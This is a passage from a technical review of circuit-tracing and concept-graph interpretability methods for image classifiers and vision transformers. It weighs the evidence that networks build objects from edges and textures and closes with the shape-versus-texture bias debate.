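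If the researchers pooled concepts from different layers, depth alone could produce some of this correlation. ResNet-50's average link scores, from the lowest of the four layers to the highest, were 0.414, 0.554, 0.476 and 0.917. A typical path from the lowest layer therefore has a strength of about 0.59, while a path from the highest layer has a strength of about 0.92 because it includes only the final link. Segments from higher layers also cover much more of the image, so the network should recognise the class in them more easily. Concepts from higher layers could then score higher on both measures even if the links between particular concepts were wrong.

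The researchers also did not remove any links. If weakening "wheels" in the eighth layer weakened "wheel on the road" in the ninth but not unrelated concepts, that would be much better evidence that the two are linked.

### Why the graphs narrow to two concepts

Kowal and colleagues built graphs of every layer for ten classes in VGG16, MobileNetV3 and a transformer called MViT. The number of concepts peaked at around 20, between 30% and 40% of the way through the network, and fell to about two in the last layer. These two usually separated the object from its background. The researchers suggest that early layers have more concepts because many classes share colours and textures, while later concepts are more specific to a class. In a separate comparison, networks trained to rely less on texture had fewer low-level concepts.

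The method's settings probably explain part of this pattern. VCC never produces more than 25 concepts in a layer, so a peak of about 20 is close to the limit. In the highest of the four layers, the average segment covered about half the image in all four networks with reported segment sizes, so images were typically split into about two pieces before VCC looked for concepts.

The rule for discarding small clusters favours the same shape. A cluster survives only if it has at least

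$$Y = -102 + \frac{217}{1 + e^{-0.0004\,t}}$$

members. If *t* is the number of segments in the layer, which seems to be the intention, a layer with 100 segments needs clusters of about 9. Spread over 25 clusters, 100 segments give an average of only four per cluster, so most clusters disappear. A layer with 1,200 segments needs clusters of about 32, but its average cluster has 48 members, so many more survive. An early layer could thus end up with more concepts than a late one simply because the method had cut its images into more pieces.

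The narrowing may still be real. A classifier's last layers have to represent varied pictures of one class similarly, and a split between object and background is plausible. But the counts describe how 50 photographs of one class cluster at a given setting, and they are far smaller than the number of features in a layer.

### A tricycle mistaken for a rickshaw

Kowal and colleagues also used VCC to investigate why a ResNet-50 mislabelled a photograph of a tricycle as "rickshaw". They cut the photograph into segments from the top down and compared each segment with the concepts in two graphs, one for tricycles and one for rickshaws. The wheel and handlebar segments were closest to tricycle concepts, but the background and a collapsible hood were closest to rickshaw concepts from the second of the four layers upwards. They conclude that the hood and the background may have caused the error.

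This is a sensible guess, and more useful than a heatmap over the hood because it also indicates what the network recognised the hood as. But it relies on which concepts are nearest to each segment, and hardly at all on the links between concepts. Nobody covered the hood to see whether the label changed to "tricycle". The background alone could have determined the label, even if the hood resembled a rickshaw's in every layer.

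### Granular Concept Circuits

In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) object that VCC's concepts don't correspond to parts of the network, so it is hard to say where a concept is located. Their method uses neurons instead of cluster centres. It also starts from a single image instead of a class, and works upwards from early or middle layers instead of down from the top.

The method begins with neurons whose activation on the chosen image ranks in the top 1% across all the images. It sets one of these neurons, *c*, to zero and measures how far each neuron *t* in the next layer falls:

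$$s_{c \to t} = \max\left(0,\ a_t - a_t^{(c=0)}\right)$$

Unlike VCC's score, this measures the size of an effect, and it comes from an ablation instead of a gradient. A statistical method for extreme values sets the threshold for a large fall. The two neurons must also share meaning, measured as the fraction of the images that most excite *c* that are also among those that most excite *t*. If this overlap is above average, the method adds the link and repeats from *t*. For one photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits, including ones the researchers labelled as sky, flags and a clock.

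The overlap test can reject links that explanations built up from edges need. A neuron for vertical lines may respond most strongly to fences, and a car neuron to cars. Their top images would then have nothing in common, so the method would reject the link even if the car neuron depended heavily on vertical lines. The links that pass tend to join neurons with similar meanings. One circuit for a peacock runs from broad blue tones to blue scales and then to blue patterns on decorative objects. In this circuit a single property becomes more specific, whereas a car detector combines different parts.

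Some of the links may also be copies. ResNet-50 keeps a running sum like a transformer's residual stream, so a neuron's value can pass through several blocks almost unchanged. In one published circuit, channel 861 appears in four blocks in a row. Setting it to zero in one block would lower it in the next even if the network computed nothing new in between.

Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images. They set all the neurons in an image's circuits to zero and measured the fall in the network's output score, then did the same with equal numbers of random neurons and of neurons outside the circuits. The falls, calculated from the average scores they report, were:

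| Network | Circuit neurons | Random neurons | Neurons outside the circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.76 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| ResNet-101 | 11.28 | 3.66 | 2.88 |
| VGG19 | 8.01 | 1.91 | 1.01 |
| MobileNetV3 | 4.39 | 2.33 | 1.46 |

Silencing circuit neurons caused an average fall of 8.60, compared with 2.35 for random neurons. For neurons outside the circuits, Kwon and colleagues give an average of 1.74, though the four networks' figures average 1.60. These large differences show that the network depends on the circuit neurons for these images. Part of the gap is expected, because each circuit starts from neurons that are unusually active on the image, and silencing active neurons has a larger effect than silencing less active ones. Random neurons with equally high activations would be a better comparison.

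The experiment removes neurons, so it provides little evidence about the links between them. Kwon and colleagues did remove and restore links in order of their scores, but only in the last block of ResNet-50, where an earlier gradient-based method did slightly better. In a study with 33 participants, 70% agreed that the new method captured more meaningful and varied concepts than VCC, but people can't see from the pictures whether the network uses a link.

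The method is more convincing as a way to diagnose mistakes. A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, "soccer ball". The score for "schipperke" rose when the researchers silenced a circuit whose pictures resembled the soccer-ball class, and also when they doubled the activations in a circuit for dog-like features. The tricycle example has no comparable experiment.

### The Interlayer Concept Graph

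In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) return to concepts that are directions instead of neurons, but they score links for individual images. They show which pixels contribute to each concept with a method similar to the one they used to trace the "Despair" feature to spilled pills.

For each layer, the method collects 50,000 activation vectors from single positions in different images, favouring positions that contribute to the network's decision. It clusters these vectors and uses the cluster centres as concepts, with eight concepts for every channel in the layer. It then represents each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few concepts plus an error. The method finds each layer's concepts independently, whereas VCC nests the segments of one layer inside those of another. It also draws on images from many classes, so it is less likely to mistake a texture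 for a bird part just because all the pictures show birds.

The weighted sums leave out a lot of the original activations. Across eight layers of ResNet-50, the error vector was between 0.37 and 0.69 times as long as the original vector, or roughly 13% to 47% of its squared length. Kim and colleagues compute links from the approximated activations, so the graph can't include anything the weighted sums leave out.

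They also tried SAEs, which other researchers use to build circuits in transformers, but rejected them partly because their dictionaries can be unstable. The SAEs had a larger error than clustering in six of the eight layers. In all six, the error was larger than the original vector, so replacing every activation with zero would have given a smaller error. This suggests something went wrong with those SAEs, so the comparison isn't good evidence against SAEs in general.

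To score a link, the researchers run the approximated activations through the layers between the two concepts and measure how well the result lines up with the later concept's direction. They call this alignment *A*. For an earlier concept with strength *u* at some position, the contribution is

$$u \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A(\alpha \hat{X})}{\partial u}\, d\alpha$$

where $\hat{X}$ stands for all the approximated activations in the earlier layer, and α scales them from zero to their full values. Adding this up over positions gives the strength of the link. The technique, called integrated gradients, uses the average slope along the way instead of the slope at the end.

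Multiplying an input by the slope at its final value can overstate its contribution, and averaging the slope between zero and that value can correct this. Suppose a unit computes max(0, *u* − 1) and *u* is 3, so the output is 2. The slope at *u* = 3 is 1, and multiplying it by *u* gives a contribution of 3, which is more than the entire output. Between 0 and 3, the slope is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so its average is 2/3. Multiplying this average by 3 gives 2, which matches the output. VCC would record only that the slope at *u* = 3 is positive.

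To check their link scores, Kim and colleagues deleted concepts from one layer of ResNet-50 in order of score, using 100 ImageNet images, and measured how quickly the alignment with a later concept fell. They also started with no concepts and added them in the same order. Integrated gradients gave the steepest fall and the fastest rise of the scoring methods they tried. This experiment comes closer to testing links than VCC's correlation does, because it changes an earlier concept and measures the effect on a later one. However, it mainly compares scoring methods, and it uses approximated activations instead of the originals.

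Restoring only some of the concepts sometimes produced a stronger alignment than restoring all of them, because concepts with positive scores are restored first and those with negative scores last. Inhibition between concepts is therefore strong enough to measure, which supports keeping the sign of a link. Kwon and colleagues' method sets negative effects to zero, so it would not detect this inhibition.

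Their graph for the house finch, a small bird with red plumage, includes a low-level concept of the kind this approach needs. A concept for "red" in a lower layer contributes to "bird chest" in a higher one, although most of the image is grey. In another example, the network labelled a tiger cat "boxer", a breed of dog. The graph links the lower half of the photograph to cat concepts and the upper half to boxer concepts.

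Kim and colleagues describe the graphs as a way to generate plausible explanations, and don't claim to have formally identified causes. Someone could test the house finch graph's prediction that removing "red" from the original activations in the lower layer would weaken "bird chest" more than removing an equally strong concept with no link to it.

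## What do sparse-feature circuits show in vision transformers?

Sparse-feature circuits trace a transformer's decision from early features for colours and lines to the name of an object. In the published examples, low-level features contribute to later features for parts and objects. But many of the strongest links carry a feature from one layer to the next without changing it much, so the evidence that the model combines simple features into complex ones is weaker than the circuit diagrams suggest.

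### SAEs and transcoders

Neurons in transformers are often polysemantic, so researchers trace links between sparse dictionary features instead. They can attach the dictionary in two places.

An SAE on the residual stream describes its state after a block, including everything earlier blocks added. To link a feature in layer 3 to one in layer 4, researchers have to work out how a change in the first would affect the second through the whole block in between, and that effect depends on the image.

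A transcoder describes a step of computation instead of a state. It is a sparse network that takes the input *x* of a feed-forward step and learns to predict the step's output:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

This looks much like the formula for an SAE, but an SAE has to return its own input, while a transcoder has to return what the feed-forward step adds to the stream. Each transcoder feature reads from the stream along one direction, its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and writes to it along another, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. With $d_s$ for the direction that an earlier feature *s* writes along and $e_t$ for the direction that a later feature *t* reads along, the direct contribution of *s* to *t* is

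$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of *s*. If a wheel feature has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1 to the later feature. The dot product is the same for every image, like a weight in a convolution, so transcoders bring back some of the weight reading that worked on InceptionV1. The formula treats the normalisation steps between blocks as fixed scaling, and it holds only while *t* is among the *k* features that the transcoder keeps. It also covers only the direct route through the stream, not what attention moves between patches.

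The two methods also differ in how they treat a feature that stays in the residual stream. Suppose block 2 writes "green" and blocks 3 to 8 don't change it. SAEs will find green in all seven layers, so a graph that joins neighbouring layers will contain six strong links from green to green, although the model computed green only once. Transcoders in the later blocks don't need a green feature, so their graph can have a single link from block 2's green to whatever later feature reads it.

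Carrying a feature forward is therefore different from composing a new one, and an explanation that builds up from edges and textures has to show how the model composes new features from simpler ones. A transcoder graph should separate the two better, although a later block can still strengthen an existing feature by writing it again.

### Scoring links and selecting features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses SAEs. Its graph has a node for each SAE feature in 11 layers of a transformer, plus an error node in each layer for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Links join neighbouring layers, and the importance of a link from *u* to *d* is

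$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

Here *m* is the score of the class minus the average score of all classes, and *u'* is the median activation of *u* across the dataset. The formula estimates how much the class score would fall if *u* returned to its median and affected the score only through *d*.

It is an estimate because it uses only the slopes at the current activations. Relying on these slopes can overstate a feature's contribution, as in the integrated-gradients example in the previous section.

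The method then selects a circuit, working back from the last layer to the first. In the last layer, it keeps the *k* features with the greatest effect on the class score. In each earlier layer, it adds up each feature's links to the features already in the circuit and keeps the *k* with the highest totals. Earlier work on language models ranked each feature by its total effect through all later features. That ranking could select a feature with a large effect through features outside the circuit, which would leave the circuit's own features unexplained.

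Each feature in the graph stands for its average over all patches. This keeps the method simple and lets the researchers add up the effects over patches before computing the slopes, which cuts the work about 200-fold. Finding a circuit takes a few seconds per image.

Slopes in vision transformers are noisy, partly because attention and normalisation disrupt them. The researchers correct for this with LibraGrad, a published method that removes some of the backward paths through these steps and rescales others. After the correction, the contributions of the features *a* and of the model's constants *b* add up exactly to the score:

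$$m = \nabla_a m \cdot a + \nabla_b m \cdot b$$

The researchers omit the second term, which they describe as reflecting interactions between features. That makes it important for the combination rule. In the toy unit from the first section, the constant determines whether the unit needs both green and round or only one of them. On a round green apple, the links from green and round have an importance of 1 under either rule, so we could not tell from the published link scores which rule the unit follows.

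### From green to Granny Smith

The Granny Smith circuit keeps the three most important features in each layer. In layers 0 to 5, the main features respond to green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and become features for round fruit by layer 8. The Granny Smith feature appears in layer 9 and stays in the residual stream until the last layer.

Most of the strong links in the drawing probably carry green, or round, or "Granny Smith", forward from one layer to the next, although they look like composition, with green and round combining to make a particular apple. The researchers compared the features' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For every feature, the most similar feature in the next layer was also in the circuit. In seven of the ten pairs of neighbouring layers, the strongest links also joined the most similar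 features.

The three exceptions are the steps from layer 0 to 1, 3 to 4 and 8 to 9. The last matters most because it produces the Granny Smith feature. According to the researchers, the error node seems to play a significant role in building the next layer's feature at these steps. So at the one step where green and round should combine, an unknown part of the result comes from information the SAE missed. The circuit is consistent with green plus round fruit, but it doesn't rule out that the apple's stem, sheen or setting contributed heavily.

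In the researchers' best example of composition, two features in layer 3 have similar link scores to one feature in layer 4. Their directions have similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with it, and the sum of the two directions has a similarity of 0.62. This increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sum of any two perpendicular directions with those similarities would have a similarity of (0.44 + 0.48)/√2, or about 0.65. Another layer 3 feature has a similarity of 0.68 by itself, which is higher than the pair's. The link scores are better evidence that both features contribute.

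Other circuits look more like a build-up from parts. For a tabby cat, the label-trained transformer has features for fur texture in layers 1 and 2 and for whiskers from layer 2 onwards. Features for whiskers and a cat's eye in layer 8 both contribute strongly to a cat-face feature in layer 9. Features for stripes and animal fur help form the final tabby feature. In DINOv2's circuit for a typewriter keyboard, the gaps between the keys activate line features in layers 0 and 1 and texture features in layers 2 and 3. These are followed by features for round, repeated shapes, and then by one for keyboards.

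In CLIP's circuits for a wall clock and an oscilloscope, by contrast, the early features mostly respond to the background. A circuit's low-level features can therefore have little to do with the object's own edges or textures.

### Curves without positions

The method can also explain a feature instead of a class, with the feature's activation as *m*. The researchers did this for a layer 3 feature that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed a line detector in layer 1, line detectors feed a curve detector in layer 2, and curve and line detectors together feed the more complex curve detector in layer 3. The order is the same as in InceptionV1, and line features also combine into curve detectors in DINOv2 and CLIP. This is some of the best evidence that transformers build shapes from edges, because contrast, line and curve features are clearly different,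 so the links between them can't just be copying.

Unlike the InceptionV1 circuit, the transformer circuit doesn't include where each line has to be. In the earlier example, a bowl has lines at −30, 0 and +30 degrees from left to right, and an arch has the same lines with the outer two swapped. If the lines are in different patches, averaging over patches gives the same line activations for both drawings, so nobody could tell from those averages whether the later feature detects bowls or arches.

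Positions affect the link scores because each score is a sum of contributions from one patch to another. But the finished graph contains only the total, and contributions of opposite sign can cancel. For example, if a wheel at the bottom of the picture adds 2 to a car feature and a wheel-like shape at the top subtracts 2, the link from "wheel" to "car" scores zero, even though the car feature depends heavily on where the wheels are.

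The researchers defend the averaging by arguing that many patches carry similar features, so interactions between patches often add little. This is reasonable for a green apple and for curves small enough to fit inside one patch, but less convincing for objects whose parts have to be in particular places, such as a car with windows above its wheels.

The position features do retain some information about layout. In one circuit, sharp position detectors in layer 0 feed a broader one in layer 1, which contributes to a layer-3 feature that is active on the left side of objects. The circuit also includes the layer-2 error node, so the SAE again missed part of what the model used.

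### What the test scores measure

The researchers tested their circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. For faithfulness, they kept only the circuit and measured how much of the class score survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

If the full model scores 11, an empty circuit scores 1 and the circuit scores 9, faithfulness is 80%. To score what they call causality, they ablated the circuit's features in one layer and measured the average percentage by which its features in later layers fell. The table shows both scores as percentages for the label-trained transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP, in that order.

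| Circuit | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2, 27.5, 27.0 | 35.6, 33.9, 31.1 |
| Features ranked by total effect | 64.9, 58.9, 50.7 | 46.9, 42.2, 40.3 |
| Features ranked by links to the circuit | 74.2, 64.1, 52.2 | 48.6, 43.4, 43.0 |
| The same, with corrected slopes | 94.1, 85.1, 82.3 | 54.5, 54.8, 53.8 |
| Neurons instead of features, with corrected slopes | 61.4, 42.8, 32.4 | not measured |

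Both improvements to the method helped, and SAE features did much better than neurons. A third score measured how much of the class score the full model lost without the circuit. It was above 99% for all three models, but random circuits reached 78% to 90%, so this score is less informative.

Each faithfulness figure is the area under a curve over 11 circuit sizes, from no features to the whole dictionary. The smallest size above zero is a thousandth of the largest dictionary, which is at least three features per layer, since feature numbers in the published circuits go above 3,000. The circuits that people read are therefore at the small end of the curve, and the average could be high even if faithfulness there were modest. A figure of 94% therefore does not mean that three features per layer account for 94% of a decision.

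The causality score comes closer to testing links, since it measures what happens inside the circuit. But, like the ablations in *Granular Concept Circuits*, it doesn't distinguish between passing a feature on to a later layer and combining features into a new one. Even in the random circuits, ablating features lowers later ones by about a third. Recomputing the score without pairs of features that have nearly the same direction would be useful.

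Strong links inside a circuit don't guarantee that the circuit accounts for the model's decision. The researchers reimplemented Cross-Layer Attribution, an earlier method for finding circuits in convolutional networks. Its circuits had causality scores of 55% to 57%, slightly higher than the new method's on average, but their faithfulness scores were only 56.3%, 41.3% and 36.7%.

### Freight cars and graffiti

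Circuits can also expose features that the model shouldn't rely on. In a circuit for a photograph of a freight car, three features in layer 9 feed the freight-car feature in layer 10: one for containers, one for wheels and one for graffiti. Many of ImageNet's freight cars have graffiti on them, so the model has learned to use graffiti to recognise them.

The researchers looked at one photograph for each of seven classes that earlier work had linked to misleading cues, including freight cars with graffiti, hummingbirds with bird feeders and koalas with eucalyptus. For each class, they picked out the misleading feature by hand and ablated it. They then tested how well the class score separated pictures of the real object from pictures that contained only the cue, such as graffiti without a freight car. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average rose from 0.854 to 0.904, compared with 0.917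 for SpuFix, a method that analyses all of a class's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848.

This is good evidence that the features matter to the model and that their labels are roughly right, and finding them took only one photograph per class. But the researchers knew in advance which cues to look for, so the result doesn't show how often someone would notice an unknown one. It also concerns a feature near the top of the network, and the edit would work just as well if we had no idea how the model detects graffiti from its edges, colours and textures.

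Comparing photographs suggests that the lower parts of these circuits are less general. The researchers took circuits with 100 features per layer and measured how much they overlapped between pairs of photographs, beyond what chance would produce. The overlap increased in the later layers for pairs from the same class but stayed low for pairs from different classes. Some of this increase follows from the method, which starts from the features that most affect the class score, and photographs of one class share that starting point.

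Even so, the low overlap in early layers limits what one circuit can explain. A path from green to "Granny Smith" describes how the model handled one photograph, and the early part of the path may change with different lighting or a different background. The researchers note that photographs of the same class can rely on different pathways, and that averaging their circuits might be meaningless.

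### Icons of abstract concepts

A picture can also stand for something that has no appearance of its own. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026; not the group that studied mouse neurons) used transcoders to study how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise icons for words like "angry". An angry icon might show a red face and a flame. The researchers proposed that the models get from pixels to "angry" through concrete concepts such as fire. This is metonymy, in which one thing stands for another that is closely related to it.

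They traced 3,000 icons, a third of them without the word itself, a third consisting mainly of the written word and a third with both. CLIP's first choice was correct for 74.3%. To measure how much each feature contributes, they start with a flow of 1 at the score for the word and divide it backwards among the features that feed it:

$$F(s) = \sum_t \frac{A_{s \to t}}{\sum_{s'} A_{s' \to t}}\,F(t)$$

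The sums include only positive links. If "face" contributes 3 to "angry" and "red" contributes 1, they receive flows of 0.75 and 0.25. If "red" also supplies half of the positive input to "face", it receives another 0.375. The flows then add up to more than 1, because the same flow counts again at each step.

Most of CLIP's flow passed through the early and middle layers, with peaks in layers 0 and 1 and in layers 4 and 5. The way flow accumulates favours early layers. In a toy model with one feature in each of 12 layers and equal links from every earlier feature and the input, half of the flow passes through the first layer and a thirteenth through the last. This makes the first peak less surprising but can't explain the second.

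Ding and colleagues also sorted the features in each layer by type. Perceptual features, such as those for colour, outline and shape, had the largest share of the flow in every layer. The shares for objects, abstract ideas and written text grew gradually with depth. This supports the general order from simple to complex, but not separate stages in which the model finishes with colours and shapes before it starts on objects. Perceptual features may be less dominant in photographs than in icons, which consist largely of flat colours and clear outlines.

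These types depend on automatic labels. GPT-5-nano listed the concepts in each icon and sorted them into types. For each icon, Ding and colleagues then labelled each feature with concepts that correlated with its activation and were present in the icon. A feature that responds to both red things and circles gets only the label "red" on an icon without a circle. This makes the paths easier to read but hides the fact that the feature is polysemantic.

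Three human annotators checked 375 concepts from the circuits. A majority agreed on a type for 319 of them, and GPT-5-nano matched that majority 84.6% of the time. The annotators judged how an icon expresses a concept, for example whether "fire" is a visible object or an idea. They did not judge whether the feature responds to fire in other images, so the 84.6% is much stronger evidence that the concepts were sorted correctly than that the features were labelled correctly.

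Some paths consisted mostly of perceptual features, and others mostly of objects. When an icon contained the written word, CLIP's paths often led from perceptual features to text features. DINOv2's did this much less, which makes sense because it never trained on captions. In one CLIP path, features labelled "black" and "stroke" led to "cartoon" and "bright", then to "font" and finally to the word "bang".

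The researchers also measured how close in meaning each feature's labels were to the target word. On some paths the similarity rose steadily, but on others it stayed flat, peaked early or fell and rose again. But a typical path has only about four features, and four different values in random order would rise steadily only once in 24 times. The analysis also rescales every path to the same average and spread, so small fluctuations look as large as big ones. The varied shapes are therefore weak evidence that CLIP moves towards a concept, away from it and back again.

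To test whether the circuits matter, the researchers added random noise to the features on the paths with the most flow. Fairly strong noise on features that carried half the flow reduced the probability of the correct word about sevenfold. Noise on the same number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect. But about 95% of the features are inactive on an average icon, so most of the control features probably were too. As with *Granular Concept Circuits*, equally active features would be a better control.

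They also kept the circuit and removed all other features. The circuit alone did no better than a random set of the same size, and with either one, the score for the correct word stayed close to its level with everything removed. Restoring the most active 3% of the other features brought back about half of the score, and restoring 4% brought back 98%. With a random set in place of the circuit, the score never recovered, however many outside features they restored. The circuit is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

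If the percentages refer to the whole dictionary, the extra 4% that Ding and colleagues describe as a small complement is about 23,600 features. The 12 transcoders have 589,824 features, and about 5% of them, or 29,500, are active on an average icon, so the extra 4% would be most of the active ones. The circuits contain 162 features on average. A readable path from "red" to "angry" would then be one part of a computation that also depends on thousands of features that the explanation leaves out.

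Dropping negative links also leaves out inhibition. InceptionV1's curve detectors need inhibition to avoid responding to curves that face the wrong way, but a flow graph of that circuit would show only the inputs that excite them. In the residual replacement model, selecting the features with the highest total scores would also miss features that mainly inhibit others. Both kinds of graph therefore show what counted in favour of a label better than what inhibition ruled out.

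### Language models that take images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders to trace circuits in Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google that can answer questions about images. The model's SigLIP vision encoder turns the image into 4,096 patches and condenses them to 256 vectors, which enter a language model with 34 layers. The transcoders are in the language model, so the circuits begin after the vision encoder and can't show how it gets from pixels to its output.

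Within the language model, Yang and colleagues still found a progression from fine visual detail, such as digits and textures, in early layers to objects and concepts in later ones. Features that combined visual and verbal meaning appeared only from around layer 20. They grouped features into circuits by hand, and found their heatmaps of the relevant image regions noisy and sometimes hard to interpret.

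In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those they had found for Earth. The later features and the answer changed to concepts related to Earth. So the planet features affect the answer, at least in the version of the model the researchers used for all their interventions, which has transcoders in place of its feed-forward steps. The experiment doesn't show what the planet features depend on, such as Mars's red colour or round outline.

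Training the transcoders on images as well as text explained more of the variance in every layer than training on text alone, especially in the middle layers. The graphs include error nodes for what the transcoders missed. The researchers often saw many nearly identical visual features active in the same graph. They suspect this is partly because each layer has a separate transcoder, which has to learn its own copy of any feature that several layers write. So transcoders reduce the problem of links that only carry a feature forward, but don't remove it.

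### Transcoders that write to several layers

A cross-layer transcoder is meant to solve this. Its features in layer *i* can help to predict the output of the feed-forward step in that layer and in every later one:

$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} z_i\,W_{\text{dec}}^{\,i \to j}$$

If several blocks write "green", one early feature can account for all of them.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on two versions of CLIP with three image collections. The transcoders' predictions explained 85% to 95% of the variance, averaged over layers. In the version with 32-pixel patches, the fit was best in the first layers and the last one, and worst in layers 7 to 9.

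A small error in each layer can grow when every layer works from the previous layer's imperfect output. To measure this, the researchers replaced feed-forward steps with the transcoder's predictions and let the errors pass through the network. These are the results on 100 ImageNet classes for the version with 32-pixel patches, which scored 80.4% unchanged:

| Steps replaced | Class token only | All tokens |
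|---|---|---|
| Last five layers | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| All 12 layers | 80.9% | 68.9% |

Accuracy holds when the transcoder replaces only the processing of the class token, which CLIP uses for its final description of the image. But the original network still processes the patches in that test, so their edges and textures never pass through the transcoder. When the transcoder also replaces the early processing of the patches, accuracy falls by 11.5 points. The fall is smaller with 16-pixel patches, where the same type of transcoder reduces accuracy from 84.3% to 80.9%.

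Ordinary transcoders did about as well, scoring 70.1% when they replaced every step for all tokens. Ding and colleagues lost much less accuracy in a similar test on icons, where replacing all 12 feed-forward steps lowered CLIP's score from 74.3% to 72.9%. Their transcoders kept 1,024 features active at a time instead of 128, and icons are simpler than photographs. Fidelity may therefore require many more active features for people to understand.

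Chatzoudis and colleagues used the cross-layer links to measure how much each layer contributes to later ones. For patches, most of each step's output came from features in the same layer. For the class token, contributions came from many layers. In the last step, removing the most important source layer lowered ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four of the 12 source layers preserved accuracy. On COCO, another collection of photographs, removing the most important source layer made almost no difference.

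The first layer still contributed noticeably to the patches' later outputs, and the researchers suggest that edges and textures may persist into deeper layers. That could well be true, but each layer's score combines all its features, so it can't distinguish an edge feature from one for colour or position. The method also leaves attention out of the sparse model. To trace an edge in one patch to an object feature in another, researchers would need scores for individual features and an account of how attention carries information between patches.

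## Do networks recognise objects by shape or by texture?

The circuits described so far mostly fit an account in which edges form contours, contours form parts, and parts in the right places form an object. A network that works this way should rely on shape. But a network could also recognise an object by adding up evidence from many small patches of fur, feathers or metal, largely regardless of where they are. Both accounts start from the same edge detectors, so finding them doesn't tell us which account is right.

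Current evidence suggests that networks use something between shape and texture. A traditionally trained ResNet-50 depends heavily on how edges are arranged within small regions, and much less on the layout of the whole object. Some recent transformers can also use the whole layout.

### Two hierarchies

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) called these accounts the shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Under the shape hypothesis, each stage combines parts from a larger area, and the positions of those parts matter at every stage. InceptionV1's car detector, for example, detects windows above wheels. Under the texture hypothesis, the layers build better and better detectors for small patches, and the last step only tallies their detections. Such a network would link edges to fur and fur to "dog", but no stage would detect the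 outline of a dog.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can only tally patches. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which no unit's receptive field is wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. The network computes the evidence for each class in each patch, then averages over the *P* patches:

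$$\text{score}_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot h(x_p)$$

Here $h(x_p)$ is the list of feature activations for patch *p*, and $w_c$ holds the weights for class *c*. Rearranging the patches changes the order of the terms but not the sum. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

BagNets still did well. With 33-pixel patches, a BagNet had the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues tested. With 17-pixel patches, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet.

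This shows that a network can do much of the task without the later stages of the shape hierarchy, but not that ordinary networks work this way. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with an algorithm that roughly preserves the statistics of local features. The accuracy of VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. Brendel and Bethge also compared the effect of masking several patches together with the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. In a BagNet, the two are exactly equal when the patches are far apart. They were nearly equal in VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less so in deeper and more accurate networks.

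However, a small patch can contain small shapes as well as texture. The patches that gave BagNets the most evidence included flamingos' beaks, letters on book covers, and the fingers of people holding up a tench, a large fish. BagNets therefore show that classifying ImageNet images rarely requires knowing how distant parts are arranged, but they don't show that texture alone is enough.

### Cats with elephant skin

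Geirhos and colleagues tested the two hypotheses with images whose shape and texture came from different categories. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 categories such as cat, car and elephant. They kept only pictures that four networks all classified correctly. They combined pairs using style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another. This gave 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of the 16 categories.

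The shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue. With $n_s$ for the number of shape answers and $n_t$ for the number of texture answers,

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

People classified by shape rather than texture 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. GoogLeNet is also called InceptionV1, the architecture in which researchers found curve detectors and a car detector. A network can evidently contain circuits for shape and still usually classify by texture.

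The networks had also done worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, but this may be because they had not been trained on images so unlike photographs. Geirhos and colleagues designed the cue-conflict images partly to avoid this problem.

They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%. Classifying these images required larger structures. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches ranked the correct class in its top five for 70.0% of ordinary images, but for only 10.0% of stylised images even when trained on them. The same ResNet-50 architecture can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, and the hierarchy it learns may differ accordingly. The Visual Concept Connectome, for instance, found fewer low-level concepts in networks trained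 to rely less on texture.

### Cropping, blurring and shape bias

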